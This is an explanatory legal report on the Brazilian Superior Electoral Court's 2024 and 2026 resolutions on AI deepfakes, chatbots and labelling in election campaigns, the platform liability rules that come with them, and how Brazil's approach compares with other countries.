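# Brazil's Superior Electoral Court and its rules on AI deepfakes in elections

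## The court, its power to make election rules, and the drafting of the 2024 resolution

The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE), Brazil's highest electoral court, organises the country's elections, writes the detailed rules for them and decides electoral disputes. On 27 February 2024, seven months before municipal elections, it approved Resolution 23.732, the "2024 resolution". The resolution banned deepfakes in campaigns, required labels on other AI-generated material, forbade chatbots that pose as candidates and made platforms liable for failing to remove certain content. It defines a deepfake as synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidacy.

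More than 150 million people in 5,568 municipalities could vote in October 2024. *Regulating the use of AI for Brazilian elections* (2024), a case study from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), places the rules among the first anywhere on generative AI in elections. The court issued them, and revised them on 2 March 2026, without a vote in Congress. The revision was for the 2026 general elections, in which Brazilians choose a president, state governors and most of Congress.

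### A court that runs elections

Brazil created its electoral courts in 1932. Until then, politicians had managed the voter rolls and the count, and the legislature decided which winners to seat. The Electoral Code of that year gave these tasks to judges, who had less to gain from the result. Getúlio Vargas, whose government had set up the courts, abolished them when he took dictatorial powers in 1937. They returned in 1945.

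The TSE has seven members. Three are justices of the Supreme Court, two come from the Superior Court of Justice (the highest court for ordinary federal law) and two are practising lawyers. According to Rede Onda Digital's *Nunes Marques assume vice-presidência do TSE e comandará a eleição presidencial*, members serve two-year terms, renewable once, and the president always comes from the Supreme Court. Because the terms are short, a different president usually leads the court at each election. The three Supreme Court justices help write the election rules and also sit on the court that hears constitutional challenges to them. The regional electoral courts (TREs), one for each state, and local electoral judges sit below the TSE.

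The rules take the form of resolutions, which bind campaigns and platforms but rank below statute. The preamble of TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) cites three provisions as its legal basis. Article 23, IX of the Electoral Code lets the court issue the instructions it thinks suitable for carrying out the Code. The other two are in the Elections Law, Congresso Nacional's *Lei nº 9.504* (1997). Article 105 lets the court issue instructions for each election after a public hearing with the parties, provided that it does not restrict rights or set penalties that the law does not contain. Article 57-J directs the court to regulate internet campaigning according to the technology available at each election.

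In practice, the court keeps a standing resolution on electoral propaganda, the Brazilian term for campaign advertising in any medium, and amends it before each election. The current one, Resolution 23.610, dates from 2019. Both the 2024 and 2026 AI rules are amendments to it.

### From broadcast slots to takedown orders

For decades, overseeing campaign messages was manageable because the state allotted parties free time on radio and television, and the court could see who was speaking, what they said and roughly how many people heard it. *Current Challenges in Digital Elections* (Kira, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) treats the 2018 presidential election as the turning point. WhatsApp had over 120 million users in a country of about 209 million, and many mobile plans let people use it without paying for data. Supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, who won, set up WhatsApp groups for audiences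 as narrow as diabetics, Uber drivers and fans of a particular football team, and sent each group tailored messages. False stories spread through the same groups.

In response, the court started a programme against disinformation in 2019, under which it signed cooperation agreements with platforms and fact-checking agencies. In 2021 it ruled that spreading false information online during the 2018 campaign could amount to abuse of the media, which makes a candidate ineligible. It also kept adding to its resolutions. The 2017 version required sponsors of paid posts to identify themselves, and the 2021 version prohibited claims that were false or taken badly out of context and could undermine the integrity of an election.

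The largest step came on 20 October 2022, ten days before the run-off between Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Resolution 23.714 empowered the TSE to order the immediate removal of posts, with fines of R$100,000 to R$150,000 for each hour of delay. The court could extend an order to identical posts elsewhere, suspend accounts that systematically spread disinformation, and block a platform that repeatedly disobeyed. The Prosecutor-General, Augusto Aras, asked the Supreme Court to suspend the resolution, but the justices refused within days. The TSE already had this precedent when it adopted rules on AI sixteen months later.

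### Why the court moved before Congress

Under the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, platforms were generally liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order. Campaigns therefore took disputes over content to court. According to Kira and colleagues, the TSE received more than 15,000 complaints about electoral disinformation in the four months before the 2022 vote.

Bill 2630/2020, which Brazilians call the "fake news bill", would have required platforms to find and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. It would also have required more transparency in political advertising and created a council to supervise the companies. The Senate passed the bill in 2020. It came close to a vote in the Chamber of Deputies in May 2023, but the Chamber shelved it after heavy lobbying by technology companies and a campaign, strongest on the right, that called it censorship.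 In November 2025, Kira and colleagues were still urging Congress to revive it or pass something similar.

A separate AI bill, 2338/2023, has advanced further, winning Senate approval in late 2024, ten months after the TSE adopted its resolution. In May 2026, the journalist Tatiana Dias (2026) reported in *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation* that the Chamber of Deputies had yet to consider it. The version she described would require visible watermarks on synthetic content.

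The court also had more time to act than Congress. Under Article 16 of the Constitution, a law that changes the electoral process does not apply to an election held within a year of its taking effect, so Congress arguably had until October 2023 to change the rules for October 2024. The TSE had until 5 March 2024, according to TRE-SP's *Caderno de Resoluções TSE Eleições 2024* (2024). DFRLab found that, before the February vote, at least three fake audio clips had already circulated on WhatsApp in which likely candidates for mayor seemed to insult opponents or public servants.

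### The drafting

In December 2023 the court set up a committee to study digital integrity and platform transparency in elections. Its members included Alexandre de Moraes, then the TSE's president, and Cármen Lúcia, the vice-president, who served as rapporteur, the justice responsible for preparing the text. Most of the others were academics and digital-rights specialists. Seven of the ten members later co-wrote the study by Kira and colleagues, so its praise for the participatory process comes from people who took part in it, which also gives its criticisms of the result more weight.

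Any person or company could then submit proposals through an online form. O Jacaré's *Sugestões sobre regras para eleições municipais podem ser feitas até hoje* (2024) announced hearings for 23 to 25 January at the court's headquarters, with Cármen Lúcia presiding and a live broadcast on YouTube. The TSE later published its *Análise de Contribuições* (2024), a long table that sets the draft beside each proposal and the rapporteur's vote to accept it, accept it in part, or reject it. Comparing the draft with the final resolution shows how much the AI articles changed in about a month.

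| Matter | Draft put to the hearings | Text approved on 27 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a label | Any content that digital technology fabricates or manipulates, AI included | Synthetic multimedia content generated with AI |
| Missing label | Exposure to a crime in Article 323 of the Electoral Code | Immediate removal, with a possible investigation |
| Deepfakes | No separate ban | Banned if used to help or harm a candidacy, even with consent |
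| Chatbots and avatars | No rule | Allowed with a label, but no simulated conversation with a candidate or other real person |
| Unlawful paid posts | Platform investigates and removes after notification | Platform acts when it detects the post or a user reports it |

The draft did not include the deepfake ban, the best-known part of the resolution. It prohibited fabricated media that spread a false belief about a candidate or the contest. One contributor proposed banning all synthetic human images and voices in campaign audio and video, and Cármen Lúcia accepted the proposal. The final article is slightly narrower, covering only content that helps or harms a candidacy. The content does not have to be false, so a candidate who clones their own voice to read out a true statement could still break the rule.

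She rejected three proposals that would have narrowed the ban. Two would have limited it to manipulation meant to make viewers believe that the person or scene was real, and the third would have allowed deepfakes that opened with a prominent warning. The table gives no reasons for the rejections, so it does not prove that she considered and dismissed a test of deception as such. But the narrower definition was available in January 2024, and the court chose a broader one.

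Proposals marked "accept" did not always enter the resolution as written. The accepted proposal on chatbots would have limited them to questions and answers programmed in advance, but the final text has no such restriction. Cármen Lúcia also marked as accepted a proposal that judges remove, on their own initiative, synthetic content that reflects badly on the electoral courts. The AI articles do not include this rule, which is fortunate because it would have protected the court from satire as well as lies.

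Platforms fared worst. At least eight proposals would have required them to act on unlawful paid posts only after a judge's ruling or order, and the rapporteur rejected them all. According to DFRLab, Google and Meta also asked the court not to hold them responsible for what users post, and the court refused.

### Three presidents

Moraes led the TSE through the 2022 election and the approval of the 2024 resolution. Dias describes his hard line towards technology companies, particularly X, which drew accusations of censorship from Elon Musk and the Trump administration. Cármen Lúcia took over on 3 June 2024, Brasil de Fato reported, and ran the municipal elections under rules she had drafted. She largely kept his approach. The court tightened the rules in March 2026, while she was still president. O Popular's *Eleições 2026 terão novas regras para uso de inteligência artificial* (2026) describes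 a ban, close to voting day, on new AI content showing candidates or public figures.

Kassio Nunes Marques became president on 12 May 2026 and promised to be firm against campaigns that misuse AI. Under him, the court has continued to defend its strict rules abroad, as TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) recorded in July. His presidency had seemed likely to bring a sharper change. Bolsonaro had appointed him to the Supreme Court, where in 2025 he voted with the minority to keep platforms' legal protection over users' posts, and Dias expected him to give more room to free speech.

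The disagreement has shown up in how the rules are interpreted. That same month, the Liberal Party (PL) showed an AI-made video of Jair Bolsonaro at the convention that nominated his son Flávio for president. According to Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026), Moraes, by then acting from the Supreme Court, and Nunes Marques took opposite positions on the video.

### Did the court exceed its powers?

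Critics say that the TSE legislated. They argue that a resolution may spell out how to apply a statute, but may not create an offence or a penalty, or contradict a federal law. This argument has good support in the statutes. Article 105 of the Elections Law expressly rules out new penalties, and since 2021 Article 23-A of the Electoral Code has confined the court's rule-making to matters that a law specifically authorises.

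Defenders answer that Congress gave the court a wider power over digital campaigning. That power came with the electoral reform of 2017, which created Article 57-J, and Kira and colleagues also trace the court's task of regulating internet campaigns to that year. Defenders sometimes mistakenly credit the 2009 reform, which put the first articles on internet campaigning into the Elections Law but also added the wording in Article 105 that forbids the court to restrict rights or invent penalties. Article 57-J is a good answer to the charge that the court had no authority to regulate AI, but it does not repeal Article 105's limit on penalties.

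The rules therefore have to be judged one at a time. The duty to label AI content is the easiest to defend, since it adapts existing advertising rules to a new tool, as Article 57-J requires. The case for the deepfake ban is less clear. Its penalty, loss of registration or mandate, already exists in Complementary Law 64 of 1990 for abuse of power and misuse of the media. The court added a declaration that using a deepfake amounts to such abuse. The 1990 law requires a judge to weigh how serious the conduct was before removing anyone, but the resolution's wording omits that step.

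The fine for false or deepfaked content is harder to justify because the court took it from Article 57-D of the Elections Law, which Congress wrote to enforce a ban on anonymous posts.

Joint liability for platforms was the rule with the weakest legal basis in February 2024, because it departed from the Marco Civil as it then stood. Many specialists thought the court had overstepped, and Kira and colleagues, despite their involvement, left it out of the rules they wanted to keep for 2026. In June 2025, the Supreme Court reinterpreted the Marco Civil, widened platforms' liability and expressly preserved the TSE's power to interpret the law on electoral matters. The ruling largely settles the question in practice, although three of the TSE's seven members also sit on the Supreme Court.

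## What campaigns may and may not do with AI

The main rules for campaigns are in Articles 9-B and 9-C of the standing resolution on electoral propaganda. Article 9-B lets campaigns use AI if they disclose it, while Article 9-C bans certain content even if they disclose it. Most of the difficulty involves material that falls under both articles.

### What needs a label

In the TSE's 2024 text, Article 9-B covers multimedia content that a campaign generates with AI to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. This would include slowing down a rival's speech to make them sound drunk. The 2026 resolution added "or equivalent technology", which makes it harder for a campaign to argue that its editing software isn't AI. The article doesn't cover written text, so a candidate can draft a manifesto with a chatbot without disclosing it.

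Whoever is responsible for the advertisement has to disclose both the fabrication or manipulation and the technology behind it. Article 9-B leaves open whether "artificial intelligence" is enough or whether the campaign has to name the tool. The notice must be explicit, prominent and accessible, and its place depends on the medium:

- Audio: at the beginning.
- Still images: a watermark, repeated in the audio description for people who cannot see it.
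- Video: at the beginning, plus a watermark and audio description.
- Print: on every page or side that carries AI content.

The article exempts adjustments that improve image or sound quality, graphics such as logos and title sequences, and customary campaign marketing devices. It gives the example of a montage that makes candidates and supporters appear to have posed together for a single photograph. Without these exemptions, a large share of ordinary posters and clips would need a warning, and voters would soon stop reading the warnings.

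The exemptions lift only the duty to label. A campaign can use software to remove crowd noise from a speech without disclosing it, but if it uses the software to remove the word "not", it changes what the speaker said and is liable under Article 9-C.

### Chatbots and avatars

Campaigns may use chatbots, avatars and other synthetic content to communicate with voters, with the same disclosure. They may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. For example, a party can run a labelled assistant on WhatsApp that explains its health policy, but the assistant cannot reply in the first person as the candidate, a former president or a footballer. This prohibition applies even if every exchange opens with a notice that the assistant is a machine.

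### Falsehoods and deepfakes

Article 9-C begins with a general ban on campaigns using fabricated or manipulated content to spread claims that are notoriously untrue or out of context and could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process. The ban applies to every medium and technique, so it covers photographs doctored by hand as well as AI-generated images.

Unlike the general ban, the deepfake ban in the article's first paragraph does not require content to be false or to risk damaging the election. It covers living, dead and fictitious people, but applies only to sound and moving images. A fabricated photograph of a candidate taking a bribe is therefore not a deepfake under this rule, although the general ban would cover it because it is false. A labelled AI picture of the same candidate dressed as a clown would probably be lawful.

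The ban on deepfakes applies even with consent. A campaign may not use a living ally's cloned voice with the ally's permission, or a dead person's with the family's. The ban protects other candidates and voters as well as the person depicted, who cannot consent on their behalf. It also covers fictitious people, which suggests the same broader purpose. An invented nurse who praises the mayor's new hospital has no reputation to protect, but her testimony could still win votes.

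The same reasoning explains why labeling a deepfake does not make it permissible. Article 9-B sets conditions for using synthetic content in general, but the deepfake ban has no exception for disclosed material. Cármen Lúcia rejected a proposal to create one in her vote as rapporteur. A label may stop viewers from believing that a dead governor really recorded an endorsement, but the campaign would still be using the governor's face, voice and popularity. Labels also disappear when people crop a video or record it from another screen.

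The election lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that this division treats similar cases inconsistently, because generative AI can now produce from nothing what deepfake software once made by altering an existing video. Their criticism is reasonable, especially when the person shown is fictitious. Article 9-B permits a labelled avatar, while Article 9-C bans synthetic video of a fictitious person that favours a candidacy, as almost all campaign material is meant to do. The TSE reduced the conflict in September 2026 when it held that a deepfake must be realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording, as Meio News reported in *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). Campaigns can now use a cartoon avatar fairly safely, but a photorealistic one is still a risk.

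### Penalties

If a label is missing or a chatbot impersonates someone, the immediate consequence is removal of the content or suspension of the service, either on the platform's own initiative or on a judge's order. The breach can also lead to an investigation for abuse, which carries the heavier penalties in Article 9-C.

Under Article 9-H, a judge may impose a fine for false content and deepfakes even if the material has been removed. The fine, set by Article 57-D of the Elections Law, ranges from R$5,000 to R$30,000. The person who published the material pays it, and so does the candidate who benefited, if the candidate knew beforehand. Article 9-H also covers breaches of Article 9, which requires candidates and parties to check content before they use it. Article 9-H does not mention Article 9-B, so the AI rules themselves set no fine for a missing label.

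Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him. In May 2026, 19 months after the vote, the TSE upheld a fine of R$15,000 in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), relying on earlier rulings that Article 57-D is not limited to anonymous posts. That answers, for the electoral courts, the objection about the origin of the fine, though the TSE was interpreting its own power. Even the maximum fine would be a minor expense for a presidential campaign, which can legally spend tens of millions of reais.

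For a well-funded candidate, the most serious penalty is loss of registration or mandate. It applies to false content as well as deepfakes, and under Complementary Law 64 a finding of abuse also makes the candidate ineligible to run for office for eight years.

Article 9-C also calls for an inquiry under Article 323 of the Electoral Code, which makes it a crime to produce, offer or sell a video containing falsehoods about parties or candidates. The punishment is two months to a year of detention, or a fine. A deepfake that conveys only true information can break the election rules without being a crime under that article.

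### Who must comply, and when

Whoever is responsible for the advertisement, usually the candidate, the party or someone working for them, must label it. Ordinary voters have more freedom. Under Article 27, courts may limit what an identifiable voter writes online only if it offends the honour or image of candidates or parties, or spreads claims the voter knows to be untrue.

In 2026 the TSE corrected a cross-reference in that article, which had pointed to a provision it had repealed in 2022 and now points to Article 9-C. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a technical note from the free-expression group ARTIGO 19 and two Brazilian research centres, Aláfia Lab and IRIS, points out that this correction may have an unintended effect. If the reference covers only the general ban on falsehoods, little has changed for voters.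 If it also covers the deepfake ban, an individual who makes AI satire could be breaking the rules without deceiving anyone. Its example is Bruno Sartori, who is known for satirical deepfakes of Brazilian politicians.

Article 33 exempts messages that individuals send consensually, in private or in restricted groups, from the propaganda rules. Someone who forwards a deepfake endorsement to a family WhatsApp group does not break the rules, but the campaign that made the clip and posted it publicly does. The exemption leaves a large gap, given how false stories spread in 2018, but closing it would require the courts to supervise private conversation.

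Article 3-C extends the labelling duty, the chatbot rule and both bans to political and electoral content published outside the campaign period. Candidates may advertise online from 16 August of the election year, according to TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso. Without this article, a party could release its deepfakes in July and let supporters circulate them in September. But the September 2026 ruling also confined the deepfake ban to electoral propaganda, which is hard to reconcile with the broader wording of Article 3-C.

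### One campaign, six uses of AI

A campaign jingle needs no label if a chatbot writes the words and a human band performs them. If AI generates the music, the recording must open with a notice. Cloning a famous singer's voice would make the jingle a banned deepfake. An invented synthetic singer may also be banned, because the ban covers the voices of fictitious people. If the tune borrows from an existing song, Article 23-A lets that song's author ask an electoral judge to stop the campaign from using it, even as a parody.

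A candidate may clean the background noise from a recorded speech without labeling it, because this is a quality adjustment. If the microphone failed for ten seconds and the campaign team fills the gap with a clone of the candidate's voice, it has altered a voice to help a candidacy, even if the clone reproduces exactly what the candidate said.

A montage showing the candidate beside a senator who supports them is also exempt. The exemption would not cover a picture with a senator who supports someone else, because it would imply a false endorsement. It also would not cover a realistic video of the candidate embracing the supportive senator, because that would be synthetic video of real people, not a still image.

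A campaign chatbot is lawful if it discloses that it is automated, describes the technology and answers as an assistant, but not if it introduces itself as the candidate. An endorsement in the cloned voice of a dead governor violates Article 9-C even if the family agrees, the label is prominent and the governor admired the candidate.

### What changed in 2026

Nunes Marques, then the TSE's vice-president, drafted the revision, which the court adopted unanimously. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) did not change the definition of a deepfake but added two rules that affect campaigns.

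The new Article 9-B, paragraph 3-A, bans anyone from publishing, republishing or paying to promote new synthetic content, even if labelled, that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) gives 4 October as the date of the first round, so the ban began on 1 October. Nunes Marques said that the ban would prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical point of the election, when a victim has little time to reply. The immediate consequence of a breach is removal of the content, as it is for a missing label.

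Boselli and colleagues think the court may have had a deepfake from Buenos Aires in mind. Hours before the city's 2025 legislative election, an AI video showed former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that his party's candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn, and urging people to vote for her opponent. But they doubt that the new rule adds much, because the deepfake ban already prohibited such videos year-round. They argue that if the court wanted to suspend even lawful, labelled AI content, it should have said so more clearly.

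The 72-hour ban adds to the deepfake ban, perhaps more than the court intended. It covers still images, which the deepfake ban does not. It also covers crude or cartoonish clips of candidates, which have not counted as deepfakes since September 2026. The exemptions for quality fixes and photomontages apply only to the labelling duty. Read literally, the rule therefore forbids campaigns from releasing a new recording of the candidate during the 72 hours if AI was used to clean up the noise, even though the same recording would have been lawful earlier. Campaigns should not have to rely on judges to overlook such cases, though a sensible judge probably would.

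The other change, in Article 9-I, lets a judge reverse the burden of proof when digital manipulation would be excessively onerous for the claimant to prove. The person accused must then show how and at which stages of production they used AI, and that the information is true. The judge has to decide to shift the burden in the particular case and give reasons. *Brazil’s Ambitious AI Electoral Framework Confronts a Test* (Nicola, 2026) describes the provision too broadly, as a general rule that a campaign must prove its video is not synthetic once someone flags it.

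Boselli and colleagues accept the purpose of the rule but fear that campaigns will use it against authentic material. A candidate recorded saying something damaging could call the recording fake and leave the publisher to prove it is real. Ordinary phone editing leaves no reliable log of whether someone used AI, and a person who reposted a clip may never have had the original. AI-detection software makes too many errors to settle the matter alone.

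Their objection is persuasive for reposted and leaked material, where the accused may know less about the recording than the accuser. It is weaker for a campaign's own advertisements, since a professional team can keep its raw footage and project files. Article 9-J may help in the harder cases by letting electoral courts make agreements with universities and other bodies that have forensic experts.

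### Other countries

Brazil bans election deepfakes year-round, and violations can lead to loss of office. Other approaches in late 2026 range from a general duty of disclosure to prison sentences.

| Place | What the rules ban or require | Period | Who enforces them | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Ban on deepfakes that help or harm a candidacy; labels on other AI media | All year, with a wider ban from 72 hours before to 24 hours after the vote | Electoral courts | Removal, fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000 for deepfakes and falsehoods, loss of registration or mandate |
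| European Union | Disclosure of deepfakes, with no specific election ban | All year | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| South Korea | Ban on realistic AI media in campaigning; labels at other times | Ban from 90 days before the vote through election day | National Election Commission, police and prosecutors | For breaking the ban, up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won |
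| India | Labels on synthetic campaign content; quick removal of misleading content | Election periods, with separate platform rules all year | Election Commission and IT ministry | No dedicated election fine; removal and penalties under other laws |
| United States | No federal ban; some states prohibit deceptive deepfakes and others require disclaimers | Varies by state | State officials and courts | Varies, from civil fines to jail |

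Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires those who use AI to create a deepfake to disclose it, so a cloned endorsement from a dead politician is lawful under that article if the campaign discloses it. According to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the disclosure duty applies from 2 August 2026 and is lighter for satire. The Act defines a deepfake as content that would falsely appear authentic. The TSE left out this kind of test in 2024 and introduced it by interpretation in 2026.

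South Korea's rule is the closest to Brazil's, because labeling a realistic deepfake does not make it legal during the 90 days before a vote. But South Korea's legislature wrote the ban, and it included realism in the definition from the start. Singapore also enacted its rule by statute. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) describes it as a ban on manipulated online election advertising that depicts candidates realistically but falsely.

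India relies more on instructions to parties and on platforms. In October 2025 its Election Commission told parties to label synthetic images and videos across at least a tenth of the visible area, and to take down misleading ones within three hours. Under separate IT rules, users of large social networks must declare synthetic content when they upload it.

In 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission applied existing consent rules to AI voices in automated phone calls, but Congress has passed no law on AI in campaign advertising. State laws differ in their aims. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) contrasts New York's election law, which concerns deception, with Wisconsin's, which covers communications intended to influence an election whether or not they deceive.

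California went further in 2024, passing one law that banned materially deceptive AI content about candidates near an election and another that required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the ban under the First Amendment and the platform law under Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. A Brazilian campaign that published a similar video of an opponent would have to persuade the court that the imitation was too crude to pass for a real recording, even if the title included the word "parody".

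## What platforms and AI companies must do

Most campaign material reaches voters through a few large companies. The 2024 resolution requires these companies to limit the spread of electoral falsehoods (Article 9-D) and makes them liable if they leave certain content online (Article 9-E). The 2026 resolution added duties for companies that offer AI systems.

### The duty of care

Article 9-D applies to any platform that carries political or electoral content. The TSE's 2024 text requires these platforms to adopt and publicise measures against claims that are notoriously untrue or seriously out of context and could harm the integrity of the electoral process. They must apply content policies that serve this aim, give users and institutions an effective way to report posts, improve their recommendation systems and disclose the results. In election years, they must also assess how their services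 affect the integrity of the vote, including the risk of gender-based political violence, and reduce the risks they find.

A platform may not sell promotion for these falsehoods, whether as boosted posts or as higher placement in search results. If it does, an electoral court can order it to run a correction free of charge, on the same terms and with the same reach. For example, if someone pays to show 200,000 people in Salvador the wrong closing time for polling stations, the platform may have to show the right time to 200,000 people at its own expense.

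Under the article, these duties rest on the companies' "social function" and "duty of care" and do not depend on notice from a judge. *Integridade da informação nas eleições e plataformas digitais* (2026), a report from the Brazilian research institute IDP, describes this approach as preventive. It also let companies choose their own measures, and in 2024 they did not have to send the court a detailed account of them.

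### Content that platforms must remove at once

Article 9-E is more specific. It makes platforms jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, if they do not immediately take down certain content and accounts during the election period. Joint liability means that a court can hold the company responsible alongside the person who posted the material. The 2024 version listed five kinds of content:

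- posts that amount to certain crimes against democratic institutions
- notorious falsehoods that affect the integrity of the election, including voting and counting
- direct threats of violence against electoral judges, staff and prosecutors, or against court buildings
- hate speech, including racism, homophobia and Nazi ideology
- AI content without the required label

The last item is much less serious than the others, yet an AI jingle without a notice falls under the same article as incitement to a coup. The labelling rule is also harder for platforms to apply, because a moderator can recognise a racist insult by reading it but may be unable to tell whether a video needed a label.

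In 2026 the TSE extended this item to AI content that breaks any of the court's bans, including the one on deepfakes. It also added political violence against women and copies of material that an electoral court has ordered removed. Boselli and colleagues wanted the court to protect LGBT candidates as well, citing the threats and coordinated abuse against the trans politicians Erika Hilton and Duda Salabert.

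They also point out that Article 9-E doesn't specify when the duty to act "immediately" begins. It could be when the post appears, when the platform learns of it, when a user complains or when a judge rules. The new item on copies adds to the confusion because it says no new court order is necessary, which could imply that the other items do require one.

### From a report to a removal

A viewer might report an unlabelled AI video in which an election official in Recife seems to admit that the voting machines switch votes. Under Article 9-D, that report is enough to require the platform to stop any promotion of the video, cut off its advertising income, block access to it and investigate the accounts behind it.

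If the platform leaves the video up, a party, candidate or electoral prosecutor can ask an electoral judge to order its removal. The judge may give the company less than 24 hours to comply. If the TSE's justices have already ruled collectively on the same video, Article 9-F obliges the judge to follow their decision. This also applies to substantially similar versions, such as a copy with the picture cropped or a few words changed. If the TSE decided that a video could stay online, a local judge may not remove it. Anyone affected by an order that goes beyond the TSE's ruling can file a complaint.

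Article 9-G created a public repository where judges can find these rulings. Each entry includes the case number, the full decision, the web address and a description of the content. The platform must record there that it has complied and, if the court asks, upload the video, the comments, engagement figures and technical data such as the IP address behind the post. The public can see the engagement figures, but only judges and authorised staff can see the rest of that material.

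Boselli and colleagues found that the repository was incomplete and hard to follow in 2024. They recommended a proper search function and immediate updates. The TSE left the article unchanged in 2026.

Article 9-F covers only falsehoods about the voting system, the electoral process and the electoral courts, not attacks on candidates. Before the 2026 campaign, a party took a federal deputy to court over what appeared to be an AI-generated video of a football match. The video showed realistic likenesses of public figures, had a caption disparaging a presidential hopeful and, according to the TSE's summary, carried no conspicuous AI notice. The party asked the court to order the video's removal, ban reposting and block copies using the file's hash, a digital fingerprint that helps platforms recognise them. The court granted part of the request in a preliminary order. Under the 2024 rules, a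 local judge would not have had to follow that decision in another case. Under the 2026 version of Article 9-E, a platform that knows of a removal order must take down equivalent posts, whatever their subject.

### The conflict with the Marco Civil

Article 9-E appeared to drop the court-order condition set by Article 19 of the Marco Civil. Congress wrote in Article 19 that the condition was meant to protect free expression and prevent censorship. The Elections Law repeats the condition for paid posts, so for those posts Article 9-E also seemed to contradict the statute that the TSE was supposed to carry out.

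The practical objection is that the rules encourage companies to delete lawful posts. A company may have to pay if it keeps an unlawful post, but it usually loses nothing by deleting a lawful one, so it will delete posts when it is unsure, which will happen often during a campaign. The court answers that companies that organise and promote political content have a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm without waiting for a judge. This argument is convincing for a false claim about polling hours, which can do its damage within a morning, but much less so for missing AI labels, because the platform has to guess how someone made a video.

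On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court held by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The justices replaced the single condition with several.

| Rule | When a platform becomes liable |
|---|---|
| Article 19 as Congress wrote it | It disobeys a specific court order |
| Supreme Court, general rule | It leaves unlawful content up after a complaint |
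| Supreme Court, attacks on a person's honour | It disobeys a court order |
| Supreme Court, paid posts and ads | Liability is presumed unless it shows that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Supreme Court, gravest crimes | It fails systemically to prevent or remove such content |
| TSE, Article 9-E | It does not remove the content "immediately" |
| TSE, Article 28, paid posts | It disobeys a court order, with four exceptions |

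The ruling exempted electoral rules, so the TSE did not have to adopt the same conditions. For the gravest crimes, the Supreme Court looks for a systemic failure and does not hold a company liable over one isolated post, while the TSE's Article 9-E has no such limit.

The Supreme Court is stricter with platforms over paid posts because the platform has approved the advertisement and taken money for it, while the TSE's Article 28 still generally requires a court order for these posts. Its four exceptions, added in 2026, cover unproven attacks on the voting machines, incitement of crimes against democracy, calls to overturn the constitutional order, and political violence against women, but not unlabelled AI content. Read literally, the rules may protect an unlabelled AI video better if someone has paid to promote it. Boselli and colleagues asked the TSE to state which article prevails.

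The 2026 resolution also protects users against wrongful removal. A platform must explain its reasons and offer an appeal, and the user can ask a court to restore the post by showing that it was lawful. These protections cover only paid content in the four exceptional categories, so a platform that removes a comedian's unpaid post after mistaking it for an unlabelled deepfake doesn't have to explain why under this rule.

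### Political ads and Google's withdrawal

Article 27-A requires companies that sell political advertising to keep a public library of the ads. The library must show each ad's content, cost, funder and target audience in real time. Users must be able to search it by keyword and advertiser, and researchers must be able to download the data automatically. The duty continues between elections. Companies already selling such ads had 60 days to comply.

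An ad counts as political if it concerns elections, parties, candidates, office-holders, government proposals, bills in Congress or "related matters", regardless of how the platform classifies it. A trade association's ad about a tax bill would count even in a year without elections.

On 24 April 2024, shortly before the deadline, Google announced that it would stop accepting political ads in Brazil from 1 May, citing the new election rules. The ban covered its search engine and YouTube. Meta, which already had an ad library, continued to sell political ads on Facebook and Instagram. TikTok and LinkedIn had banned political ads worldwide years earlier. X does not allow them in Brazil either, according to the TSE's *Memorando de Entendimento n° 23/2026* (2026).

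Campaigns therefore came to rely heavily on Meta for paid promotion. Losing Google's ads mattered more because Article 28 also bars platforms from recommending the official accounts of candidates and parties, or their posts, unless the promotion is paid. A little-known candidate for city council could no longer buy ads on YouTube, and YouTube could not lawfully recommend the candidate's official channel or videos. Google's departure also left little for the new ban on buying a rival's name as a search keyword to regulate.

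Article 27-A was meant to show the public who pays for political messages, but its effect on transparency was mixed at best. A company can avoid keeping an ad library by refusing political ads, and some will still appear on its platform. Boselli and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which TikTok's ban on political ads failed. Campaigns can also pay for attention in other ways. In 2026 the TSE banned contests that reward people for posting clips of a candidate, a practice that had spread during the previous election.

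A July 2026 TSE order partly closed the gap. If an electoral court finds paid electoral content on a platform that claims to prohibit it, the platform takes on the duties of a company that sells such ads, unless it can document earlier efforts to keep them out. Platforms that do not sell political ads must also answer the TSE's requests for information about all ads they ran during the election period. This helps the TSE investigate, but voters and journalists still have no ad library to search.

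### Cooperation with the court

The TSE has also relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, Meta, Google, TikTok, Kwai, X, LinkedIn and Telegram signed memoranda that ran until the end of the year. The companies promised to direct users to official information, train court staff and receive reports of disinformation.

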